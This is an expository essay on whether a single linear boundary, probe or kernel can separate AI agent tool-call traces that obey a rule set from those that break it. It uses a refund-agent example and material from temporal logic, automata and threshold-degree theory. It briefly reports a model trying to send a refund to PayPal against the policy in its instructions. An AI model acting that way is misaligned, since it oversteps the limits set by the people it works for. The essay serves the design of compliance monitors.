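# Can a single linear boundary separate obeying a set of rules from breaking it?

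## Rules, records of behaviour and linear boundaries

A linear classifier sorts things into two classes. It takes a list of numbers describing each thing, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If each list is treated as a point in space, the points whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a *hyperplane* in general. A point's class depends only on which side of the boundary it lies. A set of rules also divides behaviour into two classes, since a piece of behaviour either complies with all the rules or breaks at least one. Researchers in several fields have asked when a single hyperplane can separate all the compliant behaviour from all the violations.

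A linear boundary could be useful in practice because a weighted sum takes very little computation. A developer could calculate one at every step of an AI agent's work and stop the agent when the total falls below the threshold. Whether this can work depends on the rules, and even more on how the developer turns behaviour into numbers.

### A refund agent

Take an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop. It acts by calling tools, which are software functions that look up an order, export a file, send a message or pay out money. The shop gives it three rules:

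- The notice rule: if the agent exports customer data, it sends the customer a notice.
- The approval rule: if the refund is large, a manager approves it.
- The order rule: the agent makes no payment before the approval.

Real policies look much like this. The retail policy in the test suite τ-bench requires an agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else, and allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran agents under such policies. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% on conformance and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. In one scripted case, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a PayPal account even though the customer had paid by credit card and the model's instructions included the policy.

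The record of what an agent did and saw, in order, is its *trace*. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write a trace as a finite sequence of tool calls and keep four things for each call: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. An *atom* is a basic yes-or-no fact about a trace. The notice rule and the approval rule need four atoms:

- e = 1 if the agent exported customer data
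- n = 1 if it sent a notice
- l = 1 if the refund was large
- a = 1 if a manager approved

A trace in which the agent exported data, sent the notice and paid a small refund without approval becomes 1100.

Somebody has to compute the atoms, and this is harder to get right than it looks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts a tool call as an approval if the tool's name contains a string such as "approve", "consent" or "double_check", unless the name begins with a read-only prefix such as "get_". This rule is crude but explicit. The arguments below depend on the atoms being correct.

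A *rule set* is a group of several rules. A trace complies if it breaks none of them, so each whole trace gets a single yes-or-no label. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns from such labels. It receives sequences of images, each with one bit recording whether the sequence obeys a rule such as "do not package until inspection has been completed".

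A *representation* is a map from traces to vectors. The four atoms give one representation, counts of each tool call would give another, and the internal activity of a language model that reads the trace gives a third. The *compliance boundary* is the surface that divides the vectors of compliant traces from those of non-compliant ones. Ideally, the compliant traces fill a *halfspace*, meaning all the points on one side of a hyperplane. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) defines a halfspace for 0-1 vectors as a yes-or-no function f for which there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold θ such that f(x) = 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ. The two classes are then *linearly separable*.

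### One if-then rule is linear

Only one of the four combinations of e and n breaks the notice rule, namely an export without a notice. The inequality

n − e + 1/2 > 0

picks it out. The left side equals 1/2 when neither thing happened, 3/2 when the agent sent a notice without exporting anything, and 1/2 when it did both. With an export and no notice it equals −1/2. So the compliance boundary of the notice rule is a straight line in the plane of its two atoms, and a − l + 1/2 > 0 does the same job for the approval rule.

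The *margin* measures how widely the line separates the cases. It is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest example, divided by the length of the longest vector. Here the nearest points lie 1/(2√2), about 0.35, from the line, and the longest vector (export and notice both present) has length √2, so the margin is 1/4, the largest possible for any line separating these cases.

Of the sixteen possible yes-or-no rules on two atoms, fourteen are halfspaces. A combination of unconditional demands is also a halfspace. For example, "send a notice and get an approval" can be written as n + a − 3/2 > 0, and each further demand adds a term to the sum and raises the threshold.

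### Two if-then rules are not

Adding the scores for the notice rule and the approval rule does not show whether an agent obeyed both, because an approval that nobody needed makes up for a notice that the agent failed to send. Four traces are enough to prove that no choice of weights fixes this.

| Trace | Export | Notice | Large | Approval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing notable happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |
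| Everything happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | complies |
| Export without notice, small refund approved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | breaks the notice rule |
| Notice without export, large refund not approved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | breaks the approval rule |

Suppose some weights and a threshold t separate the classes, with compliant traces scoring above t and violating traces scoring t or less. Let W be the sum of the four weights. The two compliant traces score 0 and W, and both scores exceed t, so adding them gives W > 2t. One violating trace scores the weight of e plus the weight of a, and the other scores the weight of n plus the weight of l. Neither score exceeds t, so adding them gives W ≤ 2t. The two inequalities contradict each other, so no hyperplane separates the classes.

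The proof used only the fact that the four points satisfy 0000 + 1111 = 1001 + 0110. This means that the segment between the two compliant points and the segment between the two violating points cross at their common midpoint, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). If a linear boundary separated the two pairs, this midpoint would have to lie on both sides of it, because a halfspace that contains both ends of a segment also contains its midpoint.

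By Elgot's theorem, as Anthony states it, a function of 0-1 inputs is a halfspace if and only if no list of r "yes" points has the same sum as a list of r "no" points, for any r ≥ 2 and with repeats allowed. One can therefore disprove linearity by finding two such lists with equal sums, often using just four points in total, and prove it by giving the weights.

Adding more rules does not make the set linear if the new rules have atoms of their own. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) includes the fact that fixing some inputs of a halfspace always leaves a halfspace. Suppose the shop adds ten such rules. If the whole set were linear, fixing the new atoms at values that satisfy the new rules would leave the notice and approval rules linear, which they are not.

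Some pairs of conditionals can be captured by a single hyperplane. If an export requires both a notice and an approval, the two rules share a trigger, and n + a − 2e + 1/2 > 0 captures them exactly. If an export and a large refund each require a notice, the rules share a duty, and 2n − e − l + 1/2 > 0 captures them. No hyperplane works for a chain such as "if the agent exports data, it sends a notice" and "if it sends a notice, it logs the notice". With atoms in the order export, notice, log, 000 and 111 comply, while 101 and 010 do not. Both pairs sum to 111, so no hyperplane can separate them.

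The same argument shows that no line separates obeying from breaking in two well-known cases. The first is "if and only if", where the agent sends a notice when it exports data and at no other time. Here 00 and 11 comply, 01 and 10 do not, and both pairs sum to 11. Swapping the labels gives the second case, exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. These are the two rules missing from the fourteen above. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) uses XOR to explain why a learner may need richer features than the raw inputs. If the product of the two inputs is added as a third coordinate, a plane separates the cases.

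The other case is "if A then B, otherwise C". For example, a customer who paid by card gets a refund to the card, and anyone else gets store credit. With atoms in the order (paid by card, refund to card, store credit), the traces 110 and 001 comply. The violations are 101, a card customer who received only store credit, and 010, a cash customer who received a refund to a card. Each pair again sums to 111.

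### Almost linear, and linear on some data

A rule set can look nearly linear in an experiment even when no hyperplane separates compliance from violation. Papers on classifiers often report the *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Of the sixteen combinations of the four refund atoms, nine comply with both conditional rules and seven do not. The naive sum from before, (n − e) + (a − l), gives each combination a score. Of the 63 pairs of one compliant and one violating combination, this score orders 55 correctly and ties on the other 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 59/63, or about 0.94. With double the weight on the notice part and a threshold of −1/2, the classifier gets every combination right except 0110.

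The last error also disappears if the agent never sends a notice without an export and managers never review small refunds. Then n ≤ e and a ≤ l in every trace, so no surplus can cover a deficit, and n − e + a − l + 1/2 > 0 classifies every trace correctly. Both violating traces in the proof contained an unneeded notice or an unneeded approval, so neither can occur here. Linear separability therefore depends on the set of traces as well as the rules, and anyone testing for it has to deliberately include traces that combine a surplus under one rule with a deficit under the other.

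### Kernels and probes

A *kernel* is a function that gives the inner product of two items in a feature space without computing their features. For atom vectors, the ordinary inner product counts the atoms that two traces have in common, so 1100 and 1111 score 2. The square of that number, 4, is also an inner product, in a space with one coordinate for each of the sixteen ordered pairs of atoms. Bortolussi and colleagues explain that the best weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training examples. Training and prediction therefore need only the kernel values between pairs of items, however many features the space has.

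A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. To build one for the refund agent, a researcher would give a language model the text of many traces, save the vector of activations at some layer for each, label the traces as compliant or not, and fit the probe's weights and threshold. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, in which a classifier on layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

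A linear probe can read off compliance with the two conditional rules only if compliance is a linearly accessible feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines features as *linearly accessible* if, for each of them, the inner product of the activation vector f with some probe vector b recovers its value up to a small error. Features are *linearly represented* if f is a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's value. This can be written f = Az, where z lists the feature values and the columns of the matrix A are the directions. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. If at most k of m features are active at once, about k log(m/k) neurons suffice when the decoder may be non-linear, whereas a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost as k².

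If a layer of the refund agent stored nothing about a trace except the four atoms, each as a direction, any probe b on that layer would compute ⟨b, Az⟩ = ⟨Aᵀb, z⟩, which is another weighted sum of the atoms. The equal-sums proof would still hold, however many neurons the layer has. So if a probe separates the two classes perfectly on all sixteen combinations, the activations must contain something more than a linear copy of the atoms, such as a product of two atoms or the verdict on a single rule.

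### Rules about order

The order rule raises a different problem. Suppose the manager approves before the agent pays in one trace and after the agent pays in another. If the atoms record only whether a payment and an approval occurred, the two traces have the same vector but opposite verdicts, so no boundary of any shape can separate them.

Logicians write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Pnueli introduced the linear version in 1977, and De Giacomo and Vardi adapted it to finite traces in 2013, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). Three operators do most of the work. *Always* (G) means that something holds at every step from now to the end of the trace. *Eventually* (F) means that it holds now or at some later step. "A *until* B" (A U B) means that B holds now or at some later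 step and that A holds at every step before then. Three formulas show them at work:

- F export → F notice. If the agent exports data at some point, it sends a notice at some point.
- G(export → F notice). Every export has a notice at the same step or later.
- (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay. The agent does not pay until a manager approves, or it never pays at all.

The formula "F export → F notice" is the notice rule in the form that the atoms e and n capture. An agent that sends its only notice on Monday and exports the data on Tuesday satisfies it but breaks "G(export → F notice)", so checking even this plain conditional requires memory once the order matters. The third formula is the order rule. It needs its last part because "until" alone would require an approval eventually, even in a trace with no payment. Andreoni and colleagues list all three types of formula among the standard patterns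 of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes.

One can always make the order rule trivially linear by adding an atom for "a payment came before any approval". The language of Elkoussy and Perez has such a predicate, Before, which is true when the first call of one tool comes earlier than the first call of another. But then the code that computes the atom tracks the order of the calls, and the hyperplane only uses the result.

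Rules about time also differ in when a verdict is possible. An agent breaks the order rule as soon as it pays without approval, and nothing it does later undoes the violation. An "eventually" rule can't be judged broken until the trace ends, because the notice might still come, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only on finished traces. Kamath and colleagues instead call an agent compliant if its trace satisfies the specification at every step. That definition suits the order rule, but under it an agent would be breaking "G(export → F notice)" between an export and its notice. Below, verdicts apply to finished traces unless stated otherwise.

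### Three readings of the question

The question "Can a single linear boundary separate obeying a set of rules from breaking it?" can be read in at least three ways, depending on what one holds fixed.

A *free representation* is any map from traces to vectors, chosen after the rule set is fixed. A single linear boundary can then always separate compliant traces from the rest, because the vector can have one coordinate that equals 1 if the trace complies and 0 if it does not. The remaining questions are how large the vectors must be, how wide a margin they allow, and how much computation they require.

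With a *shared representation*, the same map must work for every rule set in a family, though each rule set has its own hyperplane. The four atoms work for the notice rule alone and for the approval rule alone, but not for the two rules together. A richer map would work for the pair, so the question is how many coordinates a map needs to work for every rule set in the family.

With a *trained representation*, the map is whatever a particular model computes at a particular layer, rather than one that someone chose. Only experiment can establish whether a hyperplane at that layer separates obeying a given set of rules from breaking it.

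Much of the disagreement over linear compliance boundaries comes from confusing these readings. The equal-sums proof does not show that a trained model lacks a linear boundary for the refund rules, because the model may compute more than the atoms. A successful probe on one rule set does not show that the same layer would work for another, and the existence of a suitable map is not evidence that training finds it.

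A similar problem arises in the wider literature on the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that language models store concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes told white stones from black ones with 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, call the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". They point out, for example, that a probe's weights and a vector added to the activations to change a model's behaviour are different mathematical objects, even when both are lists of the same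 length. If every activation h is re-expressed as Ah, the added vector v becomes Av, but the probe w has to become the inverse transpose of A applied to w. Without further assumptions, then, a probe that reads compliance from the refund agent's activations does not provide a direction for pushing the agent to comply.

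## The view that some representation always makes the boundary linear

If any representation is allowed, a linear boundary always exists, because one coordinate can record whether a trace obeys the rules. Kontorovich (2007) describes this construction in *A Universal Kernel for Learning Regular Languages*, mainly to exclude it. Computing that coordinate already requires judging the trace, so the linear boundary adds nothing.

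The linear view is more convincing when the features are simpler than the verdict, or when someone can choose them before knowing the rules. Such features exist for a wide range of rule sets, including rules about order, although some take a great deal of computation.

### Counting violations

Suppose that for each rule, some weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, equals 1 on every trace that breaks the rule and 0 on every trace that obeys it. Adding these sums gives another weighted sum, plus a constant, that equals the number of broken rules. This total is 0 for traces that obey every rule and at least 1 for all others, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them, however many rules there are.

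The four refund atoms alone do not allow this, but two extra features do. An agent breaks the notice rule when e = 1 and n = 0, so e(1 − n), which is e − en, equals 1 on violations and 0 otherwise. The approval rule gives l − la in the same way. With the products en and la as additional coordinates, a trace obeys both rules exactly when

e − en + l − la < 1/2.

The trace in which everything happened scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the two violating traces from the equal-sums proof score 1 each. That proof no longer applies, because the product en sums to 1 over the proof's two compliant traces and to 0 over its two violating traces.

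It matters that the sums are exact. With the earlier score for the notice rule, n − e + 1/2, an unneeded notice could hide a missing approval, but an exact indicator never has a surplus. (One inexact score is harmless if the other rules have exact ones with enough weight. The inequality a − l + 1/2 − 2(e − en) > 0 also captures both refund rules, and it needs only one product.)

The same method works for the other rules that no hyperplane on the raw atoms could separate. For "a notice if and only if there is an export", the violation indicator is e + n − 2en. For the refund to a card or in store credit, the indicator is c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − s), where c stands for payment by card, r for a refund to the card and s for store credit. This multiplies out to 1 − s − cr + cs.

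With 20 atoms, a constant, the atoms themselves and their 190 pairwise products make 211 coordinates. These same coordinates give a linear boundary for any selection of the 380 rules of the form "if this atom, then that one". A rule with two triggers, such as "if the agent exports data and the refund is large, it sends a notice", has the violation indicator el − eln, so it needs a product of three atoms. Including all such products brings the total to 1,351 coordinates. Including products of any number of atoms brings it to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which makes the boundary linear for every rule set on the 20 atoms. This works because the indicator of any single combination of atoms is a product of factors xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, which multiplies out into a sum of products of atoms, and the violation indicator of a rule set is the sum of these indicators over all the forbidden combinations.

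Computing the kernel, the inner product of two traces' coordinates, doesn't always require calculating every coordinate, even when there are a million. If s atoms equal 1 in both traces, then exactly 2ˢ of the products equal 1 on both, so the kernel for the full list of products is 2ˢ. For example, two atoms equal 1 in both 1100 and 1111, and the four products that equal 1 on both traces are the constant, e, n and en.

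Adding rules brings the two classes closer together, even with perfect features. Suppose the representation has one indicator for each of m rules, equal to 1 if a trace breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. Fully compliant traces are then at the origin, and the hyperplane where the indicators sum to 1/2 separates them from all violations. Its distance from the origin is 1/(2√m), which is 0.25 for 4 rules and 0.05 for 100. No other separating hyperplane keeps a larger distance from both classes, because the average of the m traces that break a single rule is only 1/√m from the origin. If some trace can break all the rules, the longest vector has length √m, so the margin (the distance relative to the size of the vectors) is 1/(2m), or 0.005 for 100 rules.

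This becomes a practical problem once the indicators are noisy. Suppose the rule detectors' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 4 rules, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations from a compliant trace. With 100 rules, the error's standard deviation is 0.5, so the threshold is only one standard deviation away and the monitor would flag about 16% of fully compliant traces.

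### Subsequences as features

Atoms that record only whether something happened cannot express rules about order. A richer map represents the trace as a string of letters, one for each tool call, such as *a* for an approval and *p* for a payment. A *subsequence* is what remains after erasing some letters and keeping the rest in order. Kontorovich, Cortes and Mohri (2007), in *Kernel Methods for Learning Languages*, give every possible string its own coordinate, which equals 1 if that string is a subsequence of the trace and 0 otherwise.

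Some rules need only one or two coordinates in this space. "Never pay twice" needs only the coordinate for pp, the subsequence it forbids. The agent breaks the order rule when it pays without prior approval, so if a trace contains at most one payment, the rule's violation indicator is the coordinate for p minus the coordinate for ap.

The list of coordinates is infinite, and a trace of 20 different tool calls already sets 1,048,576 of them to 1. The kernel counts the distinct subsequences that two strings share, so its value for abc and acbc is 8 (the empty string, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc). Computing it still takes little compute, because Kontorovich and colleagues do it in time proportional to the number of different letters times the product of the two strings' lengths.

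A rule is *piecewise testable* if there is some length k such that any two traces with the same subsequences of up to k letters get the same verdict. Kontorovich and colleagues also proved that, under this map, a weight vector with finitely many non-zero entries can separate traces that obey a rule from traces that break it if and only if the rule is piecewise testable. Joining piecewise testable rules with "and", "or" and "not" gives another piecewise testable rule, so the theorem covers sets of such rules. The two conditional refund rules are piecewise testable.

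The proof turns the rule into an ordered list of checks. A string is decisive if all traces that contain it get the same verdict. Every piecewise testable rule has a decisive string, and a theorem by Higman and Haines implies that only finitely many decisive strings are minimal. The construction removes all the traces that these strings decide, then repeats with the strings that are decisive among the remaining traces. Kontorovich and colleagues show that this process stops. The result is a *decision list*, in which the first check that applies determines the verdict.

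For traces with at most one payment, the order rule can be written as such a list: if ap occurs, the trace complies; otherwise, if p occurs, it does not; otherwise it complies. A list can be turned into weights by starting at the bottom and making each weight larger in magnitude than the sum of the opposing weights below it. Here the last line gets +1 (on the empty string, which every trace contains), p gets −2 and ap gets +3. A trace without payments scores 1, an unapproved payment scores −1 and an approved payment scores 2. If a longer list has alternating verdicts and one string per line, the weights run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, so the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest trace shrinks exponentially with the length of the list, at least for weights chosen this way.

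This list fails if more than one payment is allowed. The trace "pay, approve, pay" contains ap and therefore scores 2, although nobody had approved the first payment. No other list or set of finite weights can fix this. Compare the string (ap)ᵏ, which is "approve, pay" repeated k times, with (pa)ᵏ, which is "pay, approve" repeated k times. Every string of k letters made from a and p is a subsequence of both, because its first letter can come from the first pair, its second from the second pair, and so on. So the two traces have the same subsequences of up to k letters, but the first obeys the order rule and the second breaks it with its first call. This holds for every k, so the order rule is not piecewise testable when approvals and payments can repeat.

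One could replace it with a piecewise testable rule that forbids the subsequence pa, but that would be a different policy. It would prohibit an agent from getting an approval, paying, getting a second approval and paying again, and it would allow a payment that no one ever approved.

### Automaton states as features

A finite automaton can check the order rule by reading the trace from left to right, one letter at a time. Its only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Three states are enough for the order rule. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "approved" when an approval arrives, or to "broken" if a payment arrives before any approval. It never leaves either of those two states.

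A trace can be represented by the automaton's final state in a *one-hot* code, with one coordinate for each state, equal to 1 for the final state and 0 for the others. The coordinate for "broken" is 1 exactly when the trace breaks the rules, so the boundary is linear. The same holds for any rule that a finite automaton can check, including every formula of temporal logic on finite traces, because the coordinates of the rejecting states add up to 1 if the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. Each letter corresponds to a fixed matrix that maps the current one-hot vector to the next, so a monitor can update the features with one matrix multiplication for each tool call.

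The automaton also shows why subsequences failed. According to *Piecewise Testable Languages and Nondeterministic Automata* (Masopust, 2016), a rule is piecewise testable exactly when its smallest deterministic automaton meets two conditions. It must never return to a state it has left, and whenever two letters lead from one state to two different states, some string of those same letters must take both to the same state. The order rule fails the second condition because no such string takes "approved" and "broken" to the same state. The rule that every export has a notice at the same step or later fails the first because the automaton can keep moving between "notice owed" and "nothing owed".

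There are two ways to combine the automata for several rules. The first is to place their one-hot codes side by side, so the sizes add. The violation count then works as before, and ten order rules with three states each take 30 coordinates. The second is to build a joint automaton that tracks all the rules at once. Its states are combinations of the separate states, as Ghose (2019) explains in *Rational Kernels* for the more general operation of composing two machines. The sizes can therefore multiply. Ten rules about ten separate kinds of payment give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or 1,025 after merging all those in which some rule is already broken.

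Side-by-side codes are clearly preferable when every rule must hold, but they are not always enough when the rules interact. If the policy excuses some breaches when certain other rules hold, the verdict no longer depends only on the number of violations, and the representation may need products of states from different automata. The joint automaton provides all of these products.

Even a single rule can require an enormous automaton. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the rule's temporal formula, as 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c. Suppose a trace lists account codes of k bits each and ends with a refund to one account, and the rule requires that account's code to have appeared earlier. A formula can compare the codes bit by bit, and its length grows only roughly as k². But just before the refund, the automaton's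 state must record which of the 2^k possible codes have appeared. There are 2^(2^k) possible sets of codes, so the automaton needs at least 65,536 states for four-bit codes and over four billion for five-bit codes.

Encoding the state differently removes one of the two exponentials. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. Masopust gives a family of rules for which such automata need only i + 1 states, while the smallest deterministic ones are exponentially large in i. If a nondeterministic automaton accepts the violations of a rule, the representation can have a 1 for every state the automaton could be in at the end of the trace and a 0 for every other state. The trace breaks the rule exactly when the coordinates for the accepting states sum to at least 1, and this condition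 defines a halfspace. The boundary is therefore still linear, and the number of coordinates is at worst singly exponential in the length of the formula. However, the updates are no longer plain matrix multiplications, because two paths into the same state must still give a 1 rather than a 2.

### One map for every finite-state rule

The universal kernel in Kontorovich's paper makes every *regular language*, meaning any set of strings that some finite automaton recognises, linearly separable under a single map. Unlike the automaton features above, it doesn't require someone to know the rule and build its automaton.

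The map has one coordinate for every string and one for every finite automaton. For a trace x, the map sets the coordinate for x to 1, along with the coordinate for every automaton that accepts x and has no more states than x has letters. This size limit keeps the number of non-zero coordinates finite.

For a rule whose automaton has s states, a weight of 1 on that automaton's coordinate correctly classifies every trace of s letters or more. That coordinate is always 0 for shorter traces, so each compliant trace with fewer than s letters also gets a weight of 1 on its own coordinate. Every compliant trace then scores 1 and every other trace scores 0.

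Only finitely many weights are non-zero, so the hyperplane is always a positive distance from the nearest trace. For the order rule with only approvals and payments, the short compliant traces are the empty one, a, aa and ap. This gives five weights of 1 and a distance of 1/(2√5), or about 0.22. For larger automata, the number of short traces and the length of the weight vector can grow exponentially with s. Kontorovich left open whether one can prove a good bound on the margin in terms of the automaton's size.

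The vectors grow even faster. A trace of just three letters from a two-letter alphabet has 2,950 non-zero coordinates. So the distance is positive but tiny relative to the length of the vectors.

The kernel counts the automata, up to the permitted size, that accept both traces, and adds 1 if the traces are identical. Kontorovich found no efficient way to compute it exactly and conjectured that none exists. He considered it a likely candidate for #P-completeness, which would make it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. But it is easy to approximate by generating random automata and counting how many accept both traces, because between a quarter and a half of all automata do, for any two traces and any number of states. About 4,400 random automata are enough, by his formula, to estimate the count for one size to within 10%, with 95% confidence.

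That takes little compute, but it may be of limited use, because if all the counts lie between a quarter and a half of the total, the similarities differ by at most a factor of two, and an error of 10% covers a good part of that range. Kontorovich and Nadler (2009), in *Universal Kernel-Based Learning with Applications to Regular Languages*, later developed the approach into a learning algorithm with guarantees that require no assumptions about the unknown automaton or how the training strings arise. They warned, however, that computing the kernel exactly may be infeasible.

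Kontorovich, Cortes and Mohri proved that if each feature is 0 or 1 and a finite automaton can compute it, then a linear boundary with finitely many weights can only define a regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognise. Features that count events don't have this limit. The rule "no more payments than approvals in total" is a halfspace in two coordinates, the number of approvals and the number of payments, but no finite automaton can check it because the difference can grow without bound. *Languages as Hyperplanes* (Clark et al., 2011) uses string kernels to represent some mildly context-sensitive languages that finite automata cannot recognise.

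### Robustness and the kernel for signal temporal logic

Some rules concern quantities that vary over time, such as "total refunds stay below £500 for the next ten hours". *Signal temporal logic* expresses them with conditions of the form f ≥ 0 and with temporal operators that carry time limits. It also measures how well a trace satisfies a rule. The *robustness* of a rule on a trace is a signed number, positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

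- The robustness of a condition f ≥ 0 is the value of f.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

The robustness of the refund limit is 50 if refunds peak at £450 and −120 if they peak at £620. A robustness of exactly 0 doesn't settle whether the limit is obeyed, because an arbitrarily small change in the signal could make the value positive or negative.

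Because "and" takes the minimum, the robustness of a rule set is the lowest robustness value among its rules. A high value on one rule therefore cannot offset a negative value on another, as it could in a weighted sum. If the coordinates are the robustness values of two rules, the traces (10, −1) and (−1, 10) both break the set, while their midpoint (4.5, 4.5) complies. Any halfspace that contains both violating traces also contains the midpoint, so no linear boundary in these coordinates separates violation from compliance. The violation count avoided this problem only because its indicators could not exceed 1 or fall below 0.

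Bortolussi and colleagues use robustness to define a kernel, but between formulas rather than between traces. They treat a formula as an infinitely long vector with one coordinate for each possible trajectory, which holds the formula's robustness on that trajectory. The inner product of two formulas φ and ψ is

k(φ, ψ) = ∫ ρ(φ, ξ) ρ(ψ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ),

where ρ is robustness, ξ runs over trajectories and μ₀ is a probability distribution that favours trajectories without wild swings. Two formulas are similar if they tend to hold strongly on the same trajectories and fail badly on the same ones. This reverses the usual roles. The points in the space are now rules, and a trace corresponds to a weight vector that predicts which rules the trace obeys.

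In the experiments, the team approximated the integral with 10,000 random trajectories. They trained a linear predictor in the kernel's feature space on 1,000 random formulas and tested it on new ones. They used a Gaussian version of the kernel, which was about three times as accurate as the plain normalised one. For single trajectories with up to three signals, the sign of the predicted robustness was correct for more than 96% of the formulas. Most errors occurred where the true robustness was close to zero.

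They also predicted the probability that a random trajectory satisfies a formula. The median absolute error was 0.003 and the median relative error was under 1%. But at the 99th percentile, the relative error was about 82 times the true value, because some formulas almost never hold and even a small absolute error is large relative to their probability. Predictions of how often an agent commits a rare violation would fall in this range. By the team's calculation, the theoretical guarantee requires about 650,000 training formulas to ensure an accuracy within 0.05 of that on the training set, whereas a few hundred worked well in practice.

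Classifying trajectories rather than formulas requires putting both in the same space. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by giving each trajectory τ a function that equals 1 at τ and falls towards −1 for trajectories far from it. This function replaces one of the two robustness terms in the integral. The classifier describes a trajectory by a list of numbers, one for each formula in a fixed set of readable formulas, and ends in a linear layer.

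*Guided by Stars* (2025), a fuller version by the same team, changed the trajectory function and replaced the final linear layer with a small neural network. On ten standard sets of time series, such as recordings of gestures and brain signals, the system's accuracy averaged 0.64, while the averages for ten established methods ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. The system produces temporal formulas that explain its answers, which the other methods cannot do. It is weak evidence for a linear compliance boundary because its last step isn't linear, its accuracy is modest, and it classified kinds of movement or signal rather than whether a rule was obeyed.

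### Does the map do all the work?

An opponent of this view can accept every theorem above and still object that, when the features are violation indicators or automaton states, computing them is the hard part of judging the trace. On this objection, "some representation makes the boundary linear" means only that someone can check the rules by other means and then write the answer in a form that a hyperplane can separate.

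The objection is correct for features built from a known rule, although such features can still make a monitor fast. It is much weaker against kernels, because a researcher fixes a kernel before seeing any labels. The subsequence kernel is the same for every piecewise testable rule. The learner has to find the right hyperplane from labelled traces, and a different rule would give a different hyperplane in the same space.

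Fixing the map before seeing the labels is not sufficient by itself. One could give each of N training traces its own coordinate, and some hyperplane would then separate them under any labelling, including a random one. Kontorovich and colleagues use the margin to explain why this teaches the learner nothing. With high probability, the error on new traces is at most about

(R²/ρ²) · (log N)²/N,

up to a constant factor and a small extra term, where R is the length of the longest vector and ρ is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training trace. With one coordinate per trace, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so R²/ρ² grows in proportion to N and the bound never improves. For a piecewise testable rule under the subsequence map, ρ stays above a fixed positive value however many examples there are, so the bound falls towards zero as N grows.

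This guarantee requires a limit on R, which matters for agents because their traces can be long and each new kind of tool call can double the number of subsequences. A trace of 20 different calls has a vector of Euclidean length 1,024, which makes R² more than a million, and the learner could need millions of examples before the bound becomes informative. Restricting the map to short subsequences keeps R small but excludes rules that depend on longer ones.

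## The view that no compact representation serves all compound rules

A company that sells a compliance monitor to many shops would like to build the map from traces to vectors once and let each shop fit its own hyperplane. This works well for if-then rules between pairs of atoms, since the same 211 coordinates serve every selection of such rules on 20 atoms. Complexity theorists have proved that no map of reasonable size exists for some other families of rules, including the family of all pairs of linear rules joined by "and".

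### Threshold degree

The *threshold degree* of a rule set is the lowest degree of a polynomial in the atoms whose sign gives the correct verdict on every input. A halfspace has threshold degree 1, or 0 if the verdict never changes. The two refund rules together have threshold degree 2, because a weighted sum of single atoms can't give every verdict correctly unless products of two atoms are added. A rule set of threshold degree k becomes a halfspace once the representation includes every product of up to k atoms.

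Rules that offer alternatives can raise the threshold degree. Suppose a manager or a director has to approve each refund, and the customer has to receive an email or a letter. Each rule is a halfspace, but their conjunction is not. With atoms in the order manager, director, email, letter, the traces 1010 and 0101 comply and 1100 and 0011 do not, but both pairs sum to 1111, so no linear boundary separates them. Minsky and Papert studied larger versions in 1969, with m requirements and m² ways to meet each one. As Sherstov and Wu (2019) recount in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0*, the threshold degree of these versions grows at least in proportion to m, the cube root of the number of atoms. Klivans and Servedio later showed that the threshold degree of policies of this form is at most about n^(1/3) · log n if the number of requirements is at most polynomial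 in the number of atoms n.

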